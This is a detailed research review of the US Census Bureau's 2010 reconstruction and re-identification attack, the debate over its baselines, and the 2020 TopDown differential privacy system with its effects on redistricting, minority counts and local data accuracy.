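Desfontaines summarises the early results in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*. Using the commercial data, the Bureau linked 138 million people and got 38 percent of them right, or 72 percent in the smallest blocks. Using the high-quality file, it got 75 percent right, and up to 97 percent in small blocks. Abowd and colleagues later reported similar figures of 41.2 percent of 166 million people with the commercial data and 77.9 percent of 268 million with the high-quality file.

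### Whether guessing does as well

These percentages mean little without a baseline, which the Bureau did not publish at first. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) tried to supply one in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex, looked for each in every block, and found a match 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning every resident the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, not far below the 46.48 percent of reconstructed records that the Bureau had reported as matching a real person on block, age, sex, race and ethnicity.

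They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. A reconstruction should work best in small blocks, while random guessing works best in large ones because almost any combination of age and sex will turn up there. In a block of 250 people, about three-quarters of random combinations match someone.

Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation overstates how well guessing works. If a block has one 30-year-old woman and the random draws include three, they count three matches, while the Bureau's procedure counts each real person only once. Their own figures also show that guessing fails in the smallest blocks, those with fewer than ten people. Random draws there got age and sex right 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction got all four characteristics right just over 20 percent of the time.

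They attributed the Bureau's 80 percent error rate in those blocks to the five-year age bands in the tables, and perhaps to swapping. The later results fit both explanations. When ages are grouped into bands, the reconstruction matches 74 percent of original records in blocks of fewer than ten people, the same share as the swapped file does.

When the Bureau swapped half of all households in an experiment, the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent, which Ruggles and Van Riper took as a sign that most matches were accidental. Abowd and colleagues later ran a similar test. They matched 46.8 percent of records on exact age after swapping 5 percent of households, but only 32.7 percent after swapping half, a larger drop than chance alone would produce.

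*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) made the case with published data instead of a simulation. Francis, who had written the rules of the Diffix bounty programme, used a "non-attack" that guessed each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. It requires only an address and is right 75 percent of the time for 98 percent of voting-age people. The Bureau's attack was also right 75 percent of the time, but for only 85 percent of people, and it needed their age and sex as well. For 11 percent of people the non-attack is almost never wrong, because everyone in their block reported the same race and ethnicity.

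Francis ran it on a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new noise method, and the noise made almost no difference. He argued that either the noise fails to protect people, or these inferences are legitimate and the Bureau had been counting them as breaches. He thought the second was true. He also pointed out that accurate reconstruction proves nothing in itself, since anyone can use noisy counts of men and women to rebuild a file that records only sex, without harming anybody. He asked the Bureau for cases in which re-identification revealed substantially more than the Bureau intended its statistics to reveal.

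The full paper's national results support him. With the commercial data, guessing the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity is right 45.9 percent of the time, more often than the attack. The critics were therefore right that the early national figures did not demonstrate a breach of confidentiality.

Abowd and colleagues reply by applying the baseline, a guess made without the target's own data, to each person separately, which they call leave-one-out reasoning. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, an attacker who guesses "white" is right about any white resident even without that resident's record. Without the Asian resident's record, the tables would show only white people, so an attack that correctly infers the Asian resident's race must have used that resident's response.

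An exact comparison would mean removing one person, redoing the swapping and tabulation, repeating the attack, and then doing the same for millions of others. Abowd and colleagues instead compare the attack with two simple guesses: the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity, and a random combination drawn in proportion to the block's mix. They then look separately at people who differ from the most common combination in their block. These people are a local minority even if their group is large elsewhere, as with the four white residents of the Jefferson County block.

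| Group and name file | People linked by the attack | Attack right | Commonest in block right | Proportional guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial | 166.1 million | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, high-quality | 267.8 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Local minority, commercial | 1.56 million | 64.8% | 2.0% | 16.6% |
| Local minority, high-quality | 5.31 million | 68.5% | 1.7% | 17.2% |
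| Unique local minority, commercial | 0.59 million | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unique local minority, high-quality | 2.42 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The local-minority rows cover only blocks with a solution variability of zero. The people in the last two rows are also the only ones of their sex and age band in their block. An attacker who ignores the tract tables does slightly worse. Using the commercial data, that attacker gets 60.3 percent right for the local minority and 95.0 percent right for its unique members.

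The attack is right about 19 in 20 of the unique people, the cases that Francis asked for, while the majority guess is wrong about nearly all of them. An attacker holding the whole swapped file would be right 95.6 percent of the time with the high-quality data, so releasing that file would have exposed these people hardly any more. The attack also has an advantage in a much larger group, the nearly 24 million local-minority residents of blocks with fewer than 100 people. For them, it is right more than half the time and beats the proportional guess by at least 32.6 percentage points.

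The headline claim is that an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million unique local-minority residents with 95 percent accuracy, but that rate applies only to the people the attack linked. With the high-quality file, the attack linked 2.42 million of the 3.36 million residents in this group and was right about 2.30 million. The original file has a matching record for all 3.36 million, so swapping must explain nearly all of the missing links. Swapping shielded more than a quarter of these residents and left about two-thirds exposed.

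The 95 percent also does not measure how confident an attacker could be in a particular guess. The team used the confidential responses to identify the local minority, whereas an attacker sees only that a reconstructed record is unusual for its block, and some unusual records belong to households that the Bureau swapped in from elsewhere. The commercial rows for the local minority also include only people whose commercial address was correct, because the team could not classify the others. Someone who buys such a file cannot tell which addresses are correct, but that does little to protect people from a neighbour or an employer who already knows their address.

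### Whether an attacker can tell which records are right

Ruggles and Van Riper objected that an intruder could not tell whether any particular inference was true. The Bureau could confirm its matches only because it held the confidential responses.

Muralidhar and Ruggles add that the confirmation was circular. Reconstructed records have no names, so the identifier the Bureau checked came from the name file. If ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live in one block, the attack assigns their ten names to ten identical records in an arbitrary order, and the Bureau counts ten confirmed re-identifications. Only 17.4 percent of people are unique in their block by sex and age group, yet the Bureau reported linking 97 percent. Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that close to 80 percent of the links were random.

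This objection is sound against the national totals but much weaker against the figures for unique local-minority residents, because a link to the only person of that sex and age band in a block is not arbitrary. For those residents, the team tested race and ethnicity, which did come from the tables.

Where solution variability is zero, an attacker can know without confidential data that the reconstruction is correct, but only as a copy of the swapped file. To learn how often swapping makes the records misleading, the attacker needs some true answers for comparison. Abowd and colleagues accept this and suggest that a small survey might be enough. They also note that an agency could reveal this rate by publishing accuracy rates, as the Bureau did by releasing theirs.

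Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, offer a method for cases where more than one set of records fits the published tables. Their program starts with a random set of records and gradually adjusts them until their totals come close to the published ones. It then rounds the results to records that could exist. Each run ends differently because of the randomness. The researchers ran the program 100 times and ranked the records by how often they appeared.

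The reasoning is Bayesian. Suppose an attacker considers some datasets more likely than others, and each run randomly draws one that fits the tables, in proportion to how likely the attacker considers it. The share of runs that contain a record then estimates the probability that the record is real. Dick and colleagues have no proof that their program draws datasets this way, so they tested the ranking instead.

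Because the real microdata are secret, the researchers used synthetic census records released by the Bureau, covering 50 tracts and 300 blocks, and computed the same tables the Bureau had used in its early attack. They compared the attack's ranking with guesses based on increasingly detailed knowledge. The weakest guesses were drawn from the national population, and better ones from the right state, county or tract. The strongest guesses about half of a block's residents were drawn from the other half, which a real attacker could hardly do. When the attack started from random records, it beat all but the strongest guesses. It beat those too when it started from the same information.

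In tests on tracts that left the block out of each record, more than 90 percent of the top-ranked records were real, even in a list half as long as the tract's full list of distinct records. Dick and colleagues also tested data from the American Community Survey, a more detailed Census Bureau survey, using only counts of people who share two or three characteristics. More than 80 percent of those records were real even at the bottom of the ranking. All the tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer. The university's announcement, Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures*, claimed that attackers could beat any possible baseline for chance. This overstated the result, because the version of the attack with a random start did not beat every baseline.

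The ranking shows an attacker which records are more likely to be real but not how likely any of them is, as its designers acknowledge. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* and found a more damaging limit, which is that the records at the top of the list are those that the most people share. The correlation between the number of people with a given record and the number of times the program produced it was between 0.71 and 0.99. Rare records were hard to tell apart from false ones, because the program generated 4 to 48 times as many kinds of nonexistent record as there were kinds of real record.

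Dick and colleagues answered that a record can be revealing even if several people share it. They imagined two married 46-year-old men with the same race and education. If the two also have the same income and citizenship, an attacker who learns their common record knows these facts about both without telling them apart. Sánchez and colleagues replied that this works only if nobody else in the data shares the traits the attacker already knows but differs in income or citizenship, and if the attack produces no false records of that kind. The attacker must also know that the men are in the data, and may not know this when the data come from a sample survey, as in the example.

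The reply about shared records is logically correct, but for race in the census it mostly describes what Francis did with an address. Leave-one-out reasoning shows harm only for isolated people, and the ranking is bad at finding them. This may be partly because the sample of blocks included the largest in each state. Only about 10 percent of the records in the sample were unique in their block, compared with 57 percent of people nationally. The evidence of harm to isolated people therefore comes from the blocks with zero solution variability. Abowd and colleagues see no real advantage in collecting repeated solutions for the 2010 Census, because the tables allow so little variation among them.

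### Objections that remain

Nobody outside the Bureau is known to have done any of this to a real person. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's responses. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, reports no known successful attack of this type on real, pre-set statistics except the Bureau's own. Abowd and colleagues answer that malicious actors do not advertise their methods. That is true and makes the absence of known cases weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

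The critics also question whether the information is worth stealing. The census asks a few basic questions, and Ruggles and Van Riper note that much of the information is available from voter registrations and property records. Children are an exception, since legal restrictions keep many of them out of commercial databases. Desfontaines warns that someone could use the attack to locate children of a particular race, sex and age.

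The Bureau has shown a breach for race and ethnicity, which its scientists say they used only as an illustration. Other 2010 tables cover matters that people may be more anxious to hide, such as a same-sex partner, an adopted child, or more occupants than a lease allows, but these are still untested. Abowd and colleagues only sketch how to add a person's relationship to the householder. Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that this would work. They expect many blocks to have more than one solution, because the block tables break race down by both sex and age but have no similar breakdown for relationships.

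Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that traditional methods could have prevented the reconstruction, and that the choice of method matters less than the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts. The results support their claim about size. The solver could determine the records for the Jefferson County block because the Bureau had published so many exact tables about 16 people. But states need block counts to draw voting districts of equal population, so the Bureau could not simply stop publishing them.

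## How the 2020 US Census limited disclosure and what its guarantee means

For 2020, the Census Bureau still published block counts but replaced household swapping with the TopDown Algorithm, which adds random noise to counts and then builds a file of artificial records from the results. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced the redistricting data, which the Bureau released in August 2021. For every block, these data give the population by race, ethnicity and voting age, the number of people in places such as prisons and dormitories, and the number of occupied and vacant homes.

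The Bureau published the program's code and settings and kept only the random numbers secret. It could not have done the same with swapping, which protects people less once an attacker knows the details. Noise was the main protection. The Bureau also cut the content of most tables and suppressed cells in detailed tables on race and ethnicity, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023).

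### From noisy counts to artificial records

Each census block lies in one block group, each block group in one tract, and so on through counties and states up to the nation. At each level, the algorithm counts people in several ways. The most detailed count combines eight types of living quarters, two age groups (under 18 and adult), two ethnicities and 63 race categories, which makes 2,016 cells for every area. The 5.9 million blocks with living quarters together have 11.9 billion cells. The census counted 331 million people, so at least 97 percent of those cells are empty.

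The algorithm adds a separate random whole number to each cell. It draws these numbers from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives the whole number x a probability proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²). This is the bell curve restricted to whole numbers, and σ sets its width. The added noise makes some cells negative, and the counts for the blocks in a tract no longer add up to the count for the tract.

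The Bureau keeps three kinds of figures exact: the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters (such as prisons and dormitories) in each block. State populations decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Bureau treats the other two as public because it already shares such counts with local governments, which help it keep its address list up to date. The figures for how many people live in a block and for their characteristics are not exact.

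Next, the algorithm corrects the noisy counts from the top down. It finds whole, non-negative national counts close to the noisy ones, divides them among the states, divides each state's counts among its counties, and continues down to the blocks. At each step, the parts must add up to the count above them and agree with the exact figures. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that this produces a complete table for every block, which converts directly into records. For example, a cell of 3 becomes three identical records. The Bureau's existing software then computes the published tables from these records, so a figure that appears in several tables is the same in all of them.

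The correction introduces a bias that the noisy counts don't have. Suppose one block has 10 people of some kind, the other four blocks in its group have none, and the noise turns these counts into 11, 3, −1, 1 and −2. If the count for the whole group is 10, the closest non-negative counts that add up to it, measured by the sum of squared changes, are 9, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A count of zero can rise but never fall, so across many blocks the correction tends to raise zero counts and lower larger ones.

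### How the Bureau measures privacy loss

Ordinary ε-differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, however rare, and Gaussian noise cannot meet that condition for any ε. With σ = 2, a noisy count of 3 is 1.9 times as likely when the true count is 1 as when it is 0. A noisy count of 10 is nearly 11 times as likely, and the ratio keeps growing as the noisy count rises. But if the true count is 0, a noisy count of 10 or more occurs less than once in a million draws.

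The Bureau therefore used zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which limits averages of this ratio instead of its maximum. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of an output x under two neighbouring databases. Their Rényi divergence of order α, summed over all outputs, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

A program satisfies ρ-zCDP if this divergence is at most ρα for every pair of neighbours and every α above 1. When α is close to 1, the divergence is roughly the average logarithm of P(x)/Q(x). A higher α gives more weight to the most revealing outputs, and the limit rises in proportion to α.

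For Gaussian noise, the divergence is at most αΔ²/(2σ²), which gives the Bureau's formula:

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

Δ, the sensitivity, measures how far one record can move the whole list of counts. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each cell. Replacing one person with another takes 1 from one cell and adds 1 to another, so Δ² = 2 and ρ = 1/σ². The number of cells does not affect ρ, so noisy counts for 11.9 billion cells use no more of the budget than noisy counts for two. Halving σ quadruples ρ. The ρ values of separate sets of counts add up.

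The redistricting data had a total budget of ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for counts of people and 0.07 for counts of housing units. JASON's *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), a review the Bureau requested from an independent group of scientists, shows how the Bureau divided the 2.56. One set of detailed counts at a single geographic level received 9.6 percent, or ρ = 0.246, so the noise in those counts has σ = 1/√0.246, or about 2.

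Suppose one of these cells contains a single person. The noisy count is exactly 1 only 20 percent of the time, and it is 0 or lower 40 percent of the time. If the cell is empty, the noisy count is 1 or higher 40 percent of the time. One noisy count therefore reveals little about whether anyone is in the cell. An attacker can learn more by combining it with all the other counts that include the same person, but the total budget limits how much this reveals.

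About 32 percent of the budget of 2.56 went to state-level population totals, which the Bureau needed for the tribal areas within 36 states. Counts by race and ethnicity for tracts and block groups also received large shares, because enforcement of the Voting Rights Act depends on them. The detailed counts took 21 percent across all levels, which JASON found hard to justify. They match no published table, and the Bureau included them largely to make artificial records easier to produce. Without the requirement to produce those records, the Bureau could have used that share to make the published counts more accurate, or left it unused.

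### Why ε = 19.61 promises almost nothing

The Bureau converted ρ into the more familiar ε when it announced its budget, giving ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The definition that uses both ε and δ is slightly looser than the original because it adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

A single ρ implies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and a smaller δ gives a larger ε. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced the published ε of 19.61 to the sum of the Bureau's separate conversions for people (17.14) and housing units (2.47). Converting the combined ρ directly gives 17.44, the figure in the Bureau's budget document.

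Both figures are very large on this scale. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the pair allows one person's record to make an output 330 million times as likely. An attacker might know every record except the target's and have narrowed that one down to two possibilities, A and B. The attacker then runs a test on the released data that raises an alarm when the data point to B. Blind guessing would raise the alarm equally often in both cases. JASON calculated that the published pair allows a test that raises the alarm 1 percent of the time when the truth is A and 99.9999997 percent of the time when it is B.

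The conversion is the main problem. JASON noted that it understates the protection and found that other pairs on the same curve lowered the limit to 99.7 percent. Terada and colleagues avoid the conversion. A test reduces the released data to a yes or a no, and such processing cannot increase a Rényi divergence. The divergence between the distributions of yes-or-no answers is therefore also at most ρα for every α. With 1 percent false alarms, this limits the success rate to 69.8 percent.

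They then ask which ε in the original definition, without δ, would give the same limit. Under that definition, the success rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false-alarm rate. Since e^4.25 is about 70, the answer at 1 percent is ε = 4.25. (At higher false-alarm rates f, a different limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − f), can be the tighter one, so the equivalent ε does not fall steadily.)

| False-alarm rate | Highest success rate under ε = 19.61 | Highest success rate under ρ = 2.63 | Equivalent ε | Estimated actual success rate |
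|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9999997% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 99.9999997% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% |
| 10% | 99.9999997% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% |

The estimates in the last column treat the noise as a continuous Gaussian. Nobody has proved that they are upper limits, but they agree to two decimal places with simulations that Kifer and colleagues ran with the Bureau's actual settings.

The guarantee means that an attacker's test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate can detect a true case at most about 70 percent of the time. This protection is far better than the privacy-loss budget of 19.61 implies, but it is not strong. After an alarm, an attacker who started with even odds could be 98.6 percent sure of the answer, and one who started with a 1 percent suspicion could be 41 percent sure.

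The limit assumes an attacker who knows everybody else's record and sees every noisy count, including counts not used in any published table. It also covers a change to the person's whole record, including where they live. Someone who already knows the target's address and wants only their race learns nothing from the noisy population totals, which used about a third of the privacy-loss budget for data on people. Excluding that third lowers the estimated success rate, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, from 49 to about 32 percent.

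The published ε rose from 0.25 in a 2018 trial to 4.5 in a May 2020 demonstration and then to 19.61, as the Bureau responded to users who found the trial data too inaccurate. The final guarantee is still slightly stronger than the demonstration's. The demonstration used ordinary differential privacy, for which ε = 4.5 allows a success rate of 90 percent at 1 percent false alarms, while the final guarantee allows 70 percent.

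### The budget for later tables and more exact accounting

JASON objected to the Bureau's description of the redistricting budget as "global", because later publications would use the same census responses. The largest of these, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC), adds details such as exact age and household type. By the same Gaussian approximation, the DHC's budget of ρ = 4.96 alone would let a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate succeed about 80 percent of the time. An attacker can use both sets of tables, so the guarantee for the redistricting data overstates a person's protection across the whole census.

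Adding up ρ values overstates the privacy loss. Su, Su and Wang (2026) calculated the DHC's exact loss in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*. Each block belongs to one area at each of eight geographic levels, and the Bureau asked ten sets of questions about each area, so the calculation must combine 80 noisy results. Sums of whole-number noise of different widths have no simple formula like the one for continuous Gaussian noise, and the calculation has to be accurate to at least 25 decimal places.

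Earlier work had shown that the Bureau could have used less noise, but it assumed that all the noise had the same width and that neighbouring databases differ by adding or removing a record. It also needed about 1,000 hours of processor time for each division of the budget. Su and colleagues dropped both assumptions and cut the time to half an hour by skipping the parts of the calculation that contribute almost nothing. They ran it for all 946 divisions of the budget in the DHC and found that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15 to 25 percent with the same guarantee, which would make typical errors from the noise 8 to 13 percent smaller. This gain in accuracy is useful, but the guarantee would still be moderate.

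This accounting does not show how well a realistic attack would do. JASON judged the theory behind the Bureau's method sound but found it unclear whether the method, with the chosen settings, was enough to stop the attacks that had prompted it. It cited an early Bureau experiment in which noise at ε = 16 reduced the re-identification rate from 17 to 8.2 percent against an attacker who did not try to allow for the noise. Among other tests, JASON recommended measuring how well an attacker could infer the race of people who differ from most others on their block.

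### The 2010 attack against noise, swapping and suppression

Abowd and colleagues reported such a test alongside their simulated attack on the 2010 Census. They ran the 2010 responses through the 2020 system, with the settings for the DHC, and repeated the attack on the resulting tables. They also attacked tables made after swapping 5 percent of all housing units, and after swapping 50 percent. The middle columns below show the results for an attacker with the high-quality name file against the 3.36 million unique local-minority residents, the people most exposed by the 2010 tables. The last two columns cover all residents and show how many reconstructed records match an original response, with ages in bands.

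| Protection | Exposed residents linked | Attack right about race and ethnicity | Records matched, blocks under 10 people | Records matched, blocks of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 method | 2.42 million | 95.2% | 74.0% | 91.7% |
| 5% swapping | 3.19 million | 97.4% | 94.9% | 90.6% |
| 50% swapping | 2.01 million | 77.9% | 53.0% | 76.4% |
| 2020 system | 0.67 million | 21.8% | 8.0% | 76.0% |

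Against the 2020 system, the attack is barely more accurate than the proportional guess, which is right 20.2 percent of the time. It correctly infers the race and ethnicity of about 147,000 of these residents, compared with 2.3 million under the 2010 method. The 2020 system and 50 percent swapping leave about the same share of records intact in large blocks, but the 2020 system leaves a far smaller share intact in the smallest blocks, where people are easiest to single out. This is because noise distorts small counts most, while this form of swapping moved households at the same rate everywhere.

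That design put swapping at a disadvantage. In 2010, the Bureau targeted households that stood out, which is why 5 percent swapping protected small blocks less than the real 2010 method did. Targeted swapping at a high rate might have done better than the table shows, but Abowd and colleagues did not test it. Accuracy would still have been a problem, because swapping half of all homes made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did.

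Suppression, by contrast, failed because it would have removed too much data for states to draw new districts. Abowd and colleagues applied the 1980 Census rules to the four main redistricting tables and found that they would have blanked up to 83.8 percent of the cells and withheld up to 87.7 percent of the block-level tables entirely. Readers might still have worked out some of the missing values, because the 1980 rules did not include complementary suppressions, which would have removed even more data.

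The attack worked no better on the tables than on the artificial records behind them, so reconstruction gave the attacker no advantage. In 2010 the Bureau protected its tables less than its microdata, and the attack exploited that weakness, which is now gone. But all the researchers were Bureau employees or contractors at the time of the study, and the attack they tried was designed for exact tables, so an attacker who modelled the noise might do better. The result is a lower bound on the risk, far below the upper bound given by the formal guarantee.

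### Attacks on synthetic tables

*SoK*, by Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), independently compares 14 attacks on 13 ways of producing files of individual records for publication, using five datasets. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock's attacks won a 2025 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of the published records are edited from real ones, and others are synthetic, meaning that a model generated them to resemble the real data. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, and uses the published file to predict the rest.

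The method of protection mattered much more than the choice of attack. To separate leakage from good guessing, Golob and colleagues ran each attack twice, once on people whose records had gone into the file and once, as a baseline, on similar people whose records had not. In one test, the attacker tried to predict which of two income groups a person belonged to. The scores give more weight to the rarer group, so always guessing the more common one scores 50.

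| Method | Score for people in the data | Score for people outside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing records with rare combinations | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Diffusion model (synthetic) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop (synthetic) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST (synthetic, ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST (synthetic, ε = 1,000) | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

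Suppression in this study removes records with rare combinations of traits and publishes the rest unchanged, so the attacker can often look people up. The diffusion model, a type of neural network better known for generating images, produces new records but had memorised some of the real ones. MST, which builds its records from noisy counts, is one of six differentially private methods in the study. The differences for these six methods ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

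Differential privacy explains only part of this result. Synthpop and three other synthetic methods without it also showed no significant difference, and the private methods did equally well at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is worthless. In those cases, people were protected by the simplicity of the models, which keep only some of the relationships in the data. The noise did matter at lower budgets. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the attacker's average score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the method, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and 3.4 points.

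These results support using differential privacy for files of records. But Golob and colleagues did not attack published counts, and their versions of suppression and swapping differ from the ones agencies use for tables. The levelling-off above ε = 10 is also unlikely to apply to the census. The TopDown Algorithm measures every combination of the characteristics it covers, down to the block, so with a large enough budget its artificial records would become copies of the real ones.

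## The dispute over the accuracy of the 2020 Census data

People who rely on small-area counts began objecting to the noise before the Bureau published any 2020 results. Outsiders could not check the 2020 tables without the confidential responses, so the Bureau ran its new system on the 2010 responses and released the results as demonstration files. Researchers then compared these files with the original 2010 tables.

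This comparison is exact for population totals, because swapping left every block's total and voting-age population unchanged, but only approximate for race, because swapping altered those counts. The Bureau also changed its settings from one file to the next, so a study of an early file may describe errors that the final data don't have.

### Drawing electoral districts

States redraw their electoral districts after each census. Congressional districts must have populations as equal as practicable, and in many states they differ by no more than one person. For state legislatures, courts usually accept a gap of up to 10 percent between the largest and smallest districts.

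Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested two demonstration files from April 2021, with ε = 4.5 and ε = 12.2. They used software to draw thousands of realistic maps from the noisy counts, then measured the same maps with the 2010 counts. They drew 10,000 congressional maps of Pennsylvania that kept every district within 0.1 percent of the average population in the ε = 12.2 file, but 9,915 of these maps broke that limit on the 2010 counts. They concluded that the noise made it impossible to follow the principle of "One Person, One Vote" as courts and policymakers currently interpret it.

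The errors also tended to remove people from racially mixed precincts and add them to homogeneous ones, mostly by 5 to 15 people per precinct. Such errors add up where mixed precincts are next to each other. The change averaged 308 people across 70 congressional districts, but 2,151 for two districts in and around Philadelphia. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the pattern came from a Bureau rule that aimed for accuracy in the largest racial group of each area.

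The Bureau then raised the privacy budget and changed the correction step, partly in response to this work. When Kenny and colleagues repeated their tests with the final settings, the largest error in any of the congressional districts fell from 2,164 people to 319. Half of the bias in precincts remained. The Bureau had tuned its system for tracts and counties, and precinct boundaries often cut across them.

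Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Census TopDown*, using different data. They ran the Bureau's 2018 test code on records reconstructed from the 2010 tables for Texas, with privacy budgets of only ε = 0.25 to 2 for local counts. One test concerned the Voting Rights Act, under which anyone challenging a map must show that racial groups vote differently. Ballots are secret, so experts fit a line to precinct data, relating a group's share of residents to a candidate's share of votes.

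In Dallas County, 201 of the 827 precincts recorded fewer than ten votes in the election that Cohen and colleagues studied, and noise can completely change the recorded racial make-up of such a precinct. With every precinct counted equally and ε = 1, the estimate of Hispanic support for one candidate had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across noisy runs. When they weighted precincts by votes cast, the standard deviation fell to about 0.1 points. Tiny precincts distort the unweighted method, which experts were already using, even without noise. On the original counts, weighting moved the estimate of white support for the same candidate from 56 to 48 percent.

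Neither study settled how the final settings affect state legislative maps. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, tested those settings on 93 state legislative chambers, using 100,000 maps in most tests. They required every district to be within 5 percent of the average size, which is close to the courts' 10 percent rule. In the median chamber, 41 percent of the maps that met this limit on the noisy counts broke it on the exact counts.

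The errors behind this result are small. In the Louisiana Senate, the noise in a district's population has a standard deviation of 0.08 percent, or about 90 people. The simulated districts are spread almost evenly from 5 percent below the average to 5 percent above it, so the noise pushes a given district over the limit only about 0.6 percent of the time. But the map has 39 districts, so the chance that at least one crosses is about 22 percent, close to the 23.4 percent that Cianfarani and Cohen observed.

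Mapmakers can prevent violations of the 5 percent limit by leaving a margin. When the Louisiana maps were drawn to a limit of 4.5 percent on the noisy counts, none of the 100,000 exceeded 5 percent on the exact counts. A 4.5 percent limit removed every violation in more than half of the chambers, and a 4 percent limit did so in 90 percent. Kenny and colleagues' claim of impossibility is therefore wrong for state legislatures, at least when the districts consist of whole precincts. It still holds for congressional districts if the law requires them to be equal on the confidential counts, since no margin can guarantee that districts differ by no more than one person.

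Districts where a minority group forms the majority are harder to protect. Cianfarani and Cohen found that 9 percent of simulated maps for the Georgia House had a different number of majority-Black districts on the 2010 tables, almost always fewer. When their software searched for maps with as many such districts as possible, as lawyers do in voting rights cases, the figure rose to 66 percent. Such a search favours districts just above 50 percent Black, including some that are above it only because of the noise.

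Kenny and colleagues had found an error in the opposite direction in East Ramapo, a school district in New York. Of 6,774 maps with two majority-minority districts in the 2010 data, 56 percent appeared to have only one in the ε = 12.2 file. The study counted registered voters and inferred each voter's race from name and address, a method that depends on block data, whereas Cianfarani and Cohen used the census counts of voting-age residents, as the Supreme Court does. The two results are compatible, but lawyers cannot derive a simple rule for correcting the count from either one.

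### Rural areas, minorities and local services

Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022) compared county counts and growth rates from the finalised system with the 2010 tables. Counts of all residents and of non-Hispanic white residents were accurate, but those of Black, Hispanic and American Indian residents showed significant discrepancies, which grew sharply from urban to rural counties. Most swaps took place within small areas, so the 2010 county counts were nearly exact and most of these discrepancies must come from the new system.

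The noise distorts small counts most, and the small groups in rural US counties are mostly minorities. In a presentation that the National Academies summarise, Mueller reported differences of 10 percent or more for these groups in large shares of the most rural counties. He argued that "small groups and places have just as much of a right to accuracy".

Health researchers need such counts as denominators. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* found that early versions of the system undercounted Black residents and so exaggerated their rates of premature death. Estimates from a newer version were about as good as those from the older data. Analysts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), however, compared rates for several diseases and found large differences for small populations. They saw only "minimal improvements" after the Bureau revised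 the file in August 2022.

The National Academies also collected cases from local government, where the size of the area decides whether the data are usable:

- New York City's planners found five-year age groups accurate enough for their neighbourhood areas, which average about 40,000 people.
- Planners in Northern Virginia use 1,415 traffic zones to site fire stations and schools. They judged household sizes in the redistricting data unfit for use in the 503 zones with fewer than 450 people.
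- Tennessee shares tax revenue among its towns at about $115 per resident. An error of 25 people, which is possible in a town of 500, would shift nearly $3,000.

Household size became less accurate because the algorithm processed people and homes separately, so dividing one count by the other could give nonsensical results. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks that have residents but no households, households but no residents, or children but no adults. The Bureau partly fixed this in the later file, the DHC, by adding a measurement of people per occupied home.

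### How much error comes from noise and how much from correction

An outsider who sees only the published counts can't tell how much of the error comes from the random noise and how much from the later correction. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, could separate the two after the Bureau released the Noisy Measurement File, which contains the counts after the noise was added but before the correction. They compared the file for the 2010 responses with two separate runs of the final system.

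| Error in a block's total population | Average size, in people |
|---|---|
| Noise, before correction | 39.1 |
| Published count, after correction | 4.9 |
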